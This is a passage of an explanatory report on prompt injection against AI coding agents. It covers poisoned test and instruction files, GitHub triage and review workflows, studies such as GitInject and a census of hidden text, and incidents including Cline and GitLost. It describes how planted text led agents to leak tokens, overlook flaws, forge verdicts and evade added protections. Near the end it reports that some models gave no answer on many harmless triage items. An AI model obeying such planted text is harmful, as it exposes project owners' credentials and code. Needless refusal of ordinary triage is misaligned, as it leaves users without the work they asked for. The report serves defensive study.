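The rate for running tests was about 5.3 times the rate for fixing a bug (the paper gives the largest difference as 4.5-fold). Both requests had the planted code in a test file, but the installation rate in the table is harder to compare with the others because its planted code was in a configuration file. An agent that fixes a bug often runs only a few tests, so it may never reach the planted code, whereas a request to run the whole test suite is likely to trigger it.

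Unlike the other two studies, this one used ordinary malicious code, which would also have run if a developer had run the same tests by hand. An agent could add a warning, but it rarely did when its job was to run tests. In one pair of runs on the JavaScript project axios, the agent noticed a suspicious installation step while preparing the project. In the other run, where its job was to run the tests, it treated the poisoned test file as a normal part of the test setup and kept trying to make the tests pass.

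The difference in attack may also explain why Liu and colleagues found that the user's request hardly mattered. A harness loads a rule file for every request, so the planted text reaches the model whatever the user asks for. Code in a test file has no effect until something runs it, which depends largely on the request.

The style of the request had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a normal request and 20.5% with a very short, vague one. The paper suggests that vague requests either made the agent explore more and discover the planted code, or made it do less and stop before reaching it. The second explanation seems more likely, because the agent also gave slightly fewer warnings after vague requests. Vague requests would be a poor defence in any case, since the agent also completed fewer tasks.

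Adding security rules to the agent's guidance made warnings more common but barely changed the attack's success rate. The agent warned users in 10.5% of runs without any added guidance and in 14.8% with general guidance and security rules, while the attack's success rate went from 22.6% to 22.3%. Some warnings came after the code had run. Day and colleagues got a much larger benefit from a similar rule, but their attack required the agent to obey text in a README. A rule against obeying such text is less useful when the harmful code runs as part of a job the user requested.

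Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on other combinations of tool and model, without added guidance. The overall attack success rate was 23.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5, 7.7% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and 6.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running tests was the riskiest request in each case. In the paper's inventory of these runs, OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and Claude Code completed none, so planted code may have had fewer chances to run. The lower rates therefore don't necessarily mean that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer.

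### Can developers inspect a project before they trust it?

Cursor and GitHub told Pillar that users are responsible for what they load and accept. Many coding tools apply a similar idea through a dialog that asks whether the user trusts a folder before the agent starts work there. Day and colleagues describe how the agent can then often read files and use tools with little further supervision.

The vendors have a point, because opening and building a stranger's project was risky before AI tools existed, and only the user knows why she chose it. Vendors also can't make their tools ignore instruction files without removing a useful feature. GitHub's reply made sense for code completion, where a developer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

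Reading the files first makes less sense with an agent that reads a whole project and acts on it. The five projects in the AIShellJack tests were fairly small, but they had between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code, and few developers would read that much before asking an AI tool to explain it. Some planted text does not show on the screen, and text on an outside web page is not in the project folder. Even reading everything may not be enough. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that in June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated that an agent could compromise a developer's computer by following normal-looking setup steps in a repository that contained no malicious code.

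A user's trust also doesn't excuse flaws in the trust dialog. If the tool runs a project's code before a developer answers the dialog, she hasn't consented. If she lets an agent edit files but requires it to ask before running commands, she hasn't agreed to let it remove that requirement. Microsoft seems to have accepted this in the Copilot case, since it patched the flaw rather than leaving users to inspect their settings files.

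A more realistic division of responsibility would ask users to check the few files with the most influence. Instruction files and project settings are usually short enough to read before starting an agent, in a viewer that reveals hidden characters. Users would need to check them again after an update, because their earlier decision was about the old files. Vendors would have to ensure that nothing runs before the user agrees and that an agent cannot change its own permissions. Neither a quick inspection nor a trust dialog can make READMEs, source code and outside documentation safe, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do after reading them, such as a sandbox or approval prompts.

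## Instructions planted in issues and pull requests that automated agents read

A poisoned README has no effect until a developer opens the project that contains it. With issues and pull requests, the attacker can send the text directly to the maintainers. If the booking project has a triage agent, the attacker doesn't have to lure anyone, because the agent automatically reads a stranger's new issue. It does this while holding the project's credentials.

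The attacks involving downloaded projects mostly threatened one developer's computer, but a triage or review agent that follows planted instructions can expose the project's access tokens or private code.

### One automated workflow, step by step

OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex had a workflow that labelled new issues. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, use a simplified version of it to trace how a stranger's words can become an action by the project:

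1. A stranger opens an issue, and GitHub starts the workflow.
2. The workflow calls OpenAI's reusable action, which can restrict who may start the agent. This workflow let everyone start it.
3. The workflow copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instruction to choose labels.
4. The agent reads the whole prompt, uses its tools if it decides to, and returns a list of labels.
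5. A second job takes the list and applies the labels to the issue with an access token.

The project first loses control at step 3, where the stranger's text joins the maintainers' instructions in a single prompt. It loses control again at step 5, where the job treats the agent's answer as the project's own decision, even though a stranger may have shaped it. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

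Each step in this workflow does what its author intended, so nothing in it is a bug in the usual sense. A labelling agent that ignored issues from strangers would miss most of the issues it was meant to sort.

### Text that reaches an agent, and answers that reach a script

Wang and colleagues call this kind of flaw Agentic Workflow Injection and divide it into two patterns. In Prompt-to-Agent injection, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, and the agent does the damage. In Prompt-to-Script injection, the text influences a model's answer, and a later script does the damage when it uses that answer, so the model doesn't need any tools.

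GitHub's template for summarising new issues had the second flaw. The model read an issue and could only write a one-paragraph summary, but the next step pasted that summary into a shell command to post it as a comment. A prompt injection could therefore have led to a shell injection, in which the machine runs part of the summary as a command. The job had a token that could change issues. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026 so that the shell handles the summary as data, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows in other projects that still used the old version.

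A script that checks a model's answer can also miss something. Google published an example workflow in which Gemini, its language model, sorted a batch of issues and returned an issue number and labels for each. The script checked that the labels were allowed, but not that the number belonged to an issue in the batch. A planted issue could therefore change the labels on some other issue or pull request. This does little harm unless another workflow acts on the labels. Google fixed its example after the researchers reported the problem, but more than 100 other workflows had already adopted the example or a close variant.

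### How many workflows have the flaw

Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable actions identified as AI-assisted by GitHub's marketplace or a keyword search. They used a language model to classify the actions, and its answers matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions. They found that 160 actions ran an agent, 572 used a language model in a simpler way, and 301 did not use one. Workflows could supply a prompt to 453 actions, 371 actions returned text that later steps could use, and only 21 had a setting to control who could start them.

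That last figure overstates the problem. Two of the ten most widely used actions have such a setting, but those two, the main actions from Anthropic and OpenAI, account for 5,704 of the 7,258 workflow references to the ten.

The researchers then built a detector, TaintAWI, that reads workflow files without running them. It traces outsider-controlled text from the GitHub event into a prompt, and from the model's answer into later commands. It found such a route in 881 of 13,392 workflows, then discarded 362 of these because a check on the user's identity would block the route. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows scanned. Of these flaws, 343 were new and 153 had already been reported but not fixed.

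The outsider's text came from an issue in 429 of the 496 cases, and 419 cases followed the Prompt-to-Script pattern. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 cases, about half of the 795 workflows that the researchers found using it. Only 13 of the 5,212 workflows that use Anthropic's main action had the flaw. Simple jobs that summarise or label issues therefore made up a much larger share of the problem than fully autonomous agents.

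Part of the difference is probably that Anthropic's action, by default, doesn't run for someone without write access to the repository, whereas ai-inference has no such control. The detector may also undercount flaws in agents, because it looks for text that a workflow puts into a prompt, and an agent can fetch an issue by itself.

"Exploitable" here means that a stranger's text could reach a place where it might do harm. The researchers judged this from the workflow files, so the label doesn't mean that a model obeyed the text. Some of the workflows may also fail for other reasons, such as a missing credential. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that only other scanning tools had raised and found 13 real flaws that their detector had missed.

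The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, in projects that seemed to be in use. For 102 of these, the project had no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases by the time of the paper.

### Credentials that agents published

Some researchers have tested whether agents follow instructions planted in issues. In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described an attack on the triage workflow for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow put each new issue's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent could comment on and edit issues, and had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Daelman works for Aikido, a security company that sells a scanner for such flaws.

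Daelman tested a private copy of the repository with dummy credentials. An issue that looked like a complaint about a login button led the agent to write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue, where they would have been public in the real repository. The workflow passed the issue's text as a variable rather than pasting it into a command, a standard precaution against shell injection. This did not prevent the prompt injection, because the model still read the text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

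Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but it doesn't name them. Daelman also warns about a setting in Anthropic's action that lets people without write access start the agent. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with this setting could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even if the agent had fetched the issue with its own tools. OpenAI's action has a similar setting, but the action becomes vulnerable only if the project also weakens a second protection. Wang and colleagues suggest that a workflow should pass the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text through restricted commands. Aikido's tests suggest that the restrictions matter more than whether the agent fetches the text itself.

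In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that the attacker needs no outside server because the stolen credentials can come back through GitHub in a comment or a commit.

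Anthropic's tool checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan planted instructions in a pull request's title, and the agent ran commands and included credentials in its findings, which the workflow posted as a comment. The Gemini agent read a planted issue and published its own key there. The Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model: filtering the variables the agent could see, scanning for secrets and restricting network access. In his post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan says he bypassed all three.

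Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100 in November 2025, according to Tenki, a company that sells its own AI code reviewer. Google paid $1,337. Daily AI Bites, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Following that advice means not using the action to check code from strangers, which is one of the most useful jobs for a security reviewer.

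### GitInject: attacks on real workflows

Disclosures like these describe successful attacks that researchers chose to publish. For GitInject, released in June 2026 and later revised, Isbarov and colleagues tried a fixed list of attacks on several vendors' workflows and also reported the attacks that failed.

In each run, their program creates a new public repository, adds a workflow and submits an issue or pull request with planted text. GitHub then runs the workflow on its real machines. The program checks what happened, for example whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. When an attack aimed to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the result, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

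The study covered eleven attacks and five workflows. The workflows used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, an open-source agent whose own project suffered an attack of this kind in February 2026. Not every attack suited every workflow, so there were 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded:

| Aim of the attack | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 5 of 6 |
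| Discover private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the project's AI bill | 4 of 4 |

The researchers ran each attack five times on every model they tried, and on GitHub it either worked all five times or never. In the billing attack, a very long pull request description led the agent to do a lot of paid work. One pull request cost the project $1.11, and the project was still charged $0.32 when the agent refused.

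At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each of the four providers. This doesn't mean that every model was vulnerable. The only theft of information from Cline's agent, for example, was a list of private repositories, and it worked with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The next table leaves out Cline and the billing attack, and shows how many of the other attacks worked on each model:

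| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

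Six of the nine models resisted every attack through an issue or a pull request's description. Seven of the nine followed planted instruction files.

### An instruction file that nobody has accepted

The study's main finding is in the second column of results. Before a review agent starts, the workflow usually downloads the project with the pull request applied. If the contributor has added or changed a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the harness loads that version as if the project's owners had written it. A stranger can therefore write instructions for the agent that reviews their own pull request, before any maintainer has accepted the file.

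To check that the file made the difference, Isbarov and colleagues tested the same instruction separately in a pull request's description and in an instruction file. A request for the project's Gemini key failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded every time when it was in the file. They made 14 such comparisons, testing two attacks on each of the seven models that followed planted files. The attack worked only from the file in ten comparisons and from both places in the other four.

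The wording of the attacks did not explain the difference between the two locations either. The researchers had a model write ten new versions of each of two attacks and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked when placed in the instruction file, and none worked when placed in the description.

Training a model to distrust strangers' descriptions doesn't prevent this attack, because the harness presents the file as coming from the owners. Newer models may be more resistant. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files, although earlier models from the same companies had followed them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the study doesn't show why some models resisted.

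GitHub lets a workflow respond to pull requests in two main ways. The safer one withholds the project's stored secrets when the pull request comes from a fork, a stranger's copy of the repository. An attacker could still use planted files to steal the workflow's GitHub token or mislead a reviewer, but could not get the Gemini key. Google's example uses the safer option. The researchers switched it to the riskier one, which Google documents with a security warning, so the key can be stolen this way only from projects that have made the same change.

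The researchers also adapted two of the attacks on Claude Code to GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when they were placed in an instruction file. When they were placed in the description, both failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked five times and the attack on the reviewer's judgement worked once. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the owner's guidance from the contributor's text. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to those companies' own AI products.

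Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, and they warn that any result may have changed since. A one-line setting stops the workflow from leaving its GitHub token in the project folder, where several of the attacks found it, and has no downside for the project. The setting doesn't protect other keys or stop an automated reviewer from following an instruction to overlook a flaw.

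### What simulated tests missed

Many tests of prompt injection run the agent in a simulator, where a program imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results. Simulation uses fewer resources than real execution and can't harm anyone. To see how well simulators predict whether attacks on workflows succeed, Isbarov and colleagues ran the same 69 cases, each a combination of attack, model and task, in three simulators and on GitHub. On GitHub, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 cases.

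| Simulator | Real attacks missed | Failed attacks predicted to succeed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The overall agreement is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu scored higher than AgentDojo because they predicted that every attack would fail, which was correct in 55 of the 69 cases.

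The simulators missed attacks mainly because they did not contain what the attacker was looking for. A workflow on a real machine may store a token in the project folder, but an agent that obeyed the planted text and opened the same location in a simulator would find nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also counted attacks as successful that would have failed on a real machine, because it lacked the real machine's restrictions on network access and on the variables an agent can see.

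These figures are not general error rates for simulators. Six of the ten task types the researchers wrote depended on something that exists only on a real GitHub machine, so a high miss rate was likely. AgentDojo's miss rate is also based on only 14 successful attacks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.4% to 88.3%. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that these simulators were not designed for workflows and that one with more realistic machines would do better.

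Actually running the attacks also ruled out one that had looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed planting text in a failing test's error message, so that an agent that repairs failed tests would attach the project's release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The researchers dropped the attack from the study after trying it as an outsider. The workflow never started, because GitHub doesn't supply information it needs for changes that come from a fork.

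GitInject's own results are also fairly imprecise. An attack that failed all five times could still succeed in up to 43.4% of attempts, and one that worked all five times could succeed in as few as 56.6%. Even where one attack failed, a different one might succeed against the same workflow. All the workflows ran without a maintainer's approval.

### Agents that can reach other repositories

GitHub limits a workflow's automatic token to one repository. But a developer's own agent may have access to everything the developer can see, and some organisations give automated agents similarly broad access. Instructions planted in a public issue can then lead the agent to expose unrelated private projects.

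Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this in May with GitHub's MCP server, the connection that Willison used as an example of the lethal trifecta. A user, rather than an automated workflow, asked an agent in the Claude Desktop app to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions that led the agent to copy private information into a public pull request. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

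The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time. By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool use, so the user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but it gives no figures.

Invariant Labs argues that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone, because the danger comes from what an agent does with several legitimate tools. The company sells software to restrict agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems right. The server can't easily detect whether the user or a planted issue prompted a request to read a private repository. The company's claim that any agent using the server is affected goes further than its evidence, since its experiments focused on Claude Desktop.

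In August 2025 GitHub added secret scanning to the server. GitHub (2025) warned that the feature would not stop leaks of data other than secrets. The scanner might catch a leaked password or access token, but not the salary or moving plans in Invariant Labs' demonstration. GitHub (2025) also advised developers to use tokens with as few privileges as possible.

A similar leak later affected GitHub's own automated agents. In February 2026 GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows, which let developers describe a workflow in ordinary language for an agent such as Copilot or Claude to carry out, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. In July the security company Noma disclosed an attack called GitLost, in which the agent read a politely worded issue in a public repository, opened a private repository it also had permission to read, and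 posted the contents in a public comment.

Press reports blame different parties for the leak, but their accounts are compatible. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* says that the flaw has no fix in code and that GitHub had not documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. A project can prevent this leak by denying private repository access to an agent that answers public issues. But it can't configure the model to reliably ignore planted text, and a developer may not think of the danger if the documentation doesn't mention it.

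Exploiting GitLost may have taken more than posting an issue. The workflow that Noma tested started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Strangers can't normally assign issues on GitHub, so a project member or another automated job would have had to do it. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), however, describes an attacker who only had to post an issue.

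The same month, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, could lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

If a maintainer must assign an issue before an agent sees it, the maintainer can read it first, but this check fails if the text can change afterwards. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Khan describes an attacker who opens a legitimate issue, waits for a maintainer to assign it to GitHub's Copilot agent, then immediately replaces the text with instructions the maintainer hasn't approved. At the time, an attacker could also start a workflow by opening a pull request against the agent's work. GitHub closed that route on 22 May 2025 and restricted it further in December.

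## Real attacks: known incidents and how common they are

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far as demonstrations, often with dummy credentials or in their own repositories. Real attackers have also targeted AI coding tools and their users. In the three best-known incidents, attackers published unauthorised versions of popular developer tools. AI agents were involved in all three, but only one probably began with prompt injection.

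### Three compromised releases

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for the editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with inappropriate privileges in the system that builds the extension. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process included that code in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the attacker got in through a pull request. The two accounts may be compatible, since AWS doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the token.

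According to Amazon's description of the flaw, reproduced in *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, the injected code would have called Amazon Q's command-line tool. Nudge Security says the aim was to delete users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented this, and BeyondMachines quotes AWS as saying no customer resources were affected. AWS replaced the token and released version 1.85.0.

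The attacker got in with a credential, and the extension's own code would have called the AI tool. This was not prompt injection in the strict sense, because the attack did not depend on an agent treating untrusted text as an instruction.

The Nx attack on 26 August 2025 did far more damage. Nx is a tool for managing large code projects, with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem, that the attacker opened a pull request with shell commands in its title. A workflow that checked titles ran those commands, which gave the attacker a token that could change the repository. The attacker then used the publishing workflow to steal the project's token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of Nx.

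Those versions searched users' computers for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 such repositories. Strumpflohner puts the exposure at four hours, but the Nx advisory that OSV reproduces lists two of the packages as removed only at 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after publication. The attackers got in through shell injection, and AI tools were involved only once the malware was running.

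The third case involved Cline, the open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a triage agent that ran Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent could run shell commands, so instructions in an issue's title could lead it to run a stranger's code. The triage job couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a file cache with the nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens. An attacker could therefore tamper with files that the release job would later use.

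Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that he reported it on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

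On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in it and no theft of user data, but whoever published it could have used the same token to release something much worse.

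The flaw was certainly a prompt injection vulnerability. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in his planted title every time. He also found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way for this person to have got in, but not a proven one. Neither he nor Rizwan identifies the issue used in the attack.

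Nx and Cline both stopped using long-lived npm tokens afterwards. This protects their releases whether an attacker gets into a workflow through shell injection or prompt injection.

### Later incidents

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began a week of attacks on workflows in projects from Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials. The account said it was an autonomous AI agent doing security research.

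At least one of its attacks was a prompt injection, and it failed. Pillar Security reports that the attacker replaced the instruction file in a project where Claude Code reviewed pull requests, and that Claude Code refused the planted instructions within 82 seconds. Datadog reported that its Claude workflow also blocked a prompt injection, according to a summary on sysdesign-wiki. The attacker had more success with ordinary methods. After stealing credentials from Aqua's security scanner Trivy, it published a malicious editor extension that started developers' AI agents with the widest permissions and prompted them to collect secrets. As with Amazon Q and Nx, the malicious code ran first and then used the agent.

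Other attackers have tried to get an agent to choose their package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a campaign called PromptMink, which the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group. In February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of the malicious packages to a trading program. ReversingLabs thinks attackers now design such packages so that coding assistants will choose them. That would be steered advice, but the report doesn't describe any planted instruction that made Claude choose the package.

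In June, the software firm CodingEagles reported in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious npm package had used prompt injection to hijack the firm's coding agent and had spread to more than eight projects. The firm diagnosed its own infection, so this is weaker evidence than the Cline case.

On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a clearer case, an AGENTS.md file it had found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told Codex to change its settings, connect to an attacker's MCP server and install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Forever's product blocked the package and the researchers didn't know how the file had got into the folder. When they reproduced the attack in isolation, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the attacker's program, Codex ran the program in more than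 90% of attempts.

A week later someone published a tampered Claude Code extension on the marketplace for the Cursor editor, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor estimated that it affected at most 5,000 users. The extension ran its malicious code as soon as it loaded, so this was not prompt injection either.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Incidents like these don't show how common attacks are. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published a broader count, based on a search of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI tools.

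These included every public issue and pull request that people and bots created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The other 47.6 million came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and included comments and reviews dating back to August 2025. The researchers also checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

Searching for suspicious phrases didn't work. In a trial on one month of data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false positives, mostly ordinary English or people discussing and testing prompt injection. So the researchers looked for hidden text of any kind and then narrowed it down:

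| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| After keeping only those with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| After screening by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| After a second check by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| After removing text from the projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| After manual review | 2,281 |

Reviewers checked all 5,251 items by hand and removed ordinary notes to people, owners' tests of their own agents, declared security tests, and messages that only conventional programs read.

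Of the 2,281 remaining texts, 43 were attacks, or about one attack for every 3.3 million items. Another 345 were defensive, such as a request that agents leave part of a form to a human, and 374 steered what an agent wrote, for example by setting the language of its reviews. The other 1,519 were messages from projects to their own agents.

### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets, such as the access token of the workflow that ran the agent. Sixteen tried to make the agent do some other job for the attacker, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance so that an issue would pass a security check. One account posted eleven of the sixteen, all on the same day, asking any agent that worked on its issues to promote the account's repositories first. Without those eleven, attempts to steal secrets make up 19 of 32 attacks.

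More than half of the attacks (24) addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually a triage agent. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had presumably read the workflow. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

The average rate is a poor guide to any one project's risk. At one attack in 3.3 million items, a project that received a thousand issues and comments a year would be attacked about once every 3,300 years, but Google's Gemini CLI repository received four attacks in less than six months.

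Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and the attackers' accounts that still exist had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

They found four more attacks in READMEs, but only two distinct texts, each of which appeared in a repository and its renamed copy. One was the instruction to buy a digital token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to download and run a whole AI training process without asking the user. Its author may only have wanted to save users some clicking, but following it would also have removed their chance to refuse. A separate check of 250,000 READMEs in new repositories found no attacks.

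On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attack texts were still online and intact, between seven weeks and eleven months after they were posted. Seven of the eight deleted texts belonged to the account with the promotional issues, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. A triage agent usually reads an issue only when it is new, but a coding agent that later searches old issues for context can still read the planted text.

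### Projects' hidden messages to their own agents

Attacks showed no clear trend over the four months of complete data, but projects' messages to their own agents rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. The number of projects using these messages rose from 11 to 69. In one project, several agents share a list of issues. Before starting work on an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that claimed the issue first gets it.

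These messages are useful, but anyone who can comment can post an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If an agent acts on such a message without checking who posted it, a stranger could forge an approval. They didn't examine whether the projects make that check, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real messages.

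The growth figures need some caution because five projects account for 56% of all the messages found. The true number of messages is much larger, though, because almost half of those found were in comments, and the study covered only a small sample of comments.

### Why most of the alarms were false

The AI classifier labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, and manual reviewers confirmed 32 of them, or about 3%. Of the others, 830 were not aimed at agents in any relevant way, 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, and 56 were defensive or steering texts. The classifier also put 11 real attacks in the wrong category, so it correctly labelled 32 of the 43 known attacks, or 74%.

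A classifier that is wrong 97% of the time when it raises an alarm sounds useless. But its 987 false alarms came from 142.7 million items, so the whole process wrongly raised the alarm on only about one item in 145,000. The low success rate comes mostly from the rarity of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all items that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Here p is about 0.3 per million, s is 0.74 and f is about 6.9 per million, which gives 3%. Even a classifier that caught every attack would reach only about 4% with the same rate of false alarms. To make half its alarms real, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless item in 3.3 million.

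The researchers had asked the first model to flag anything doubtful, which suits a study where people check the results much better than it suits an automatic filter. A filter that blocked everything this classifier called an attack would have blocked about 31 harmless items for each real attack, including many messages that projects rely on. The ratio is better in a repository that attracts more attacks, because p is higher there.

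### Replaying the attacks

The census doesn't show whether the attacks worked, so Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 issues and pull requests to five models, each playing the kind of agent that the attack had targeted. The models could ask to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were imitations that took no real action. Each model gave one response per item. The researchers then repeated the test without the hidden text to check that any harmful action came from the attack.

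| Model | Attacks followed | No answer | No answer without hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the injected instructions in four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures came when it acted as a triage agent. This is worrying because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

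Claude Opus resisted every attack, but it returned no answer for about half of the items. When a triage agent returns no answer, the issue stays unsorted, so an attacker who can't steal a token can still stop the agent from doing its job. Some of the Claude models' refusals continued after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the text didn't cause them. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted every attack and still answered every time.

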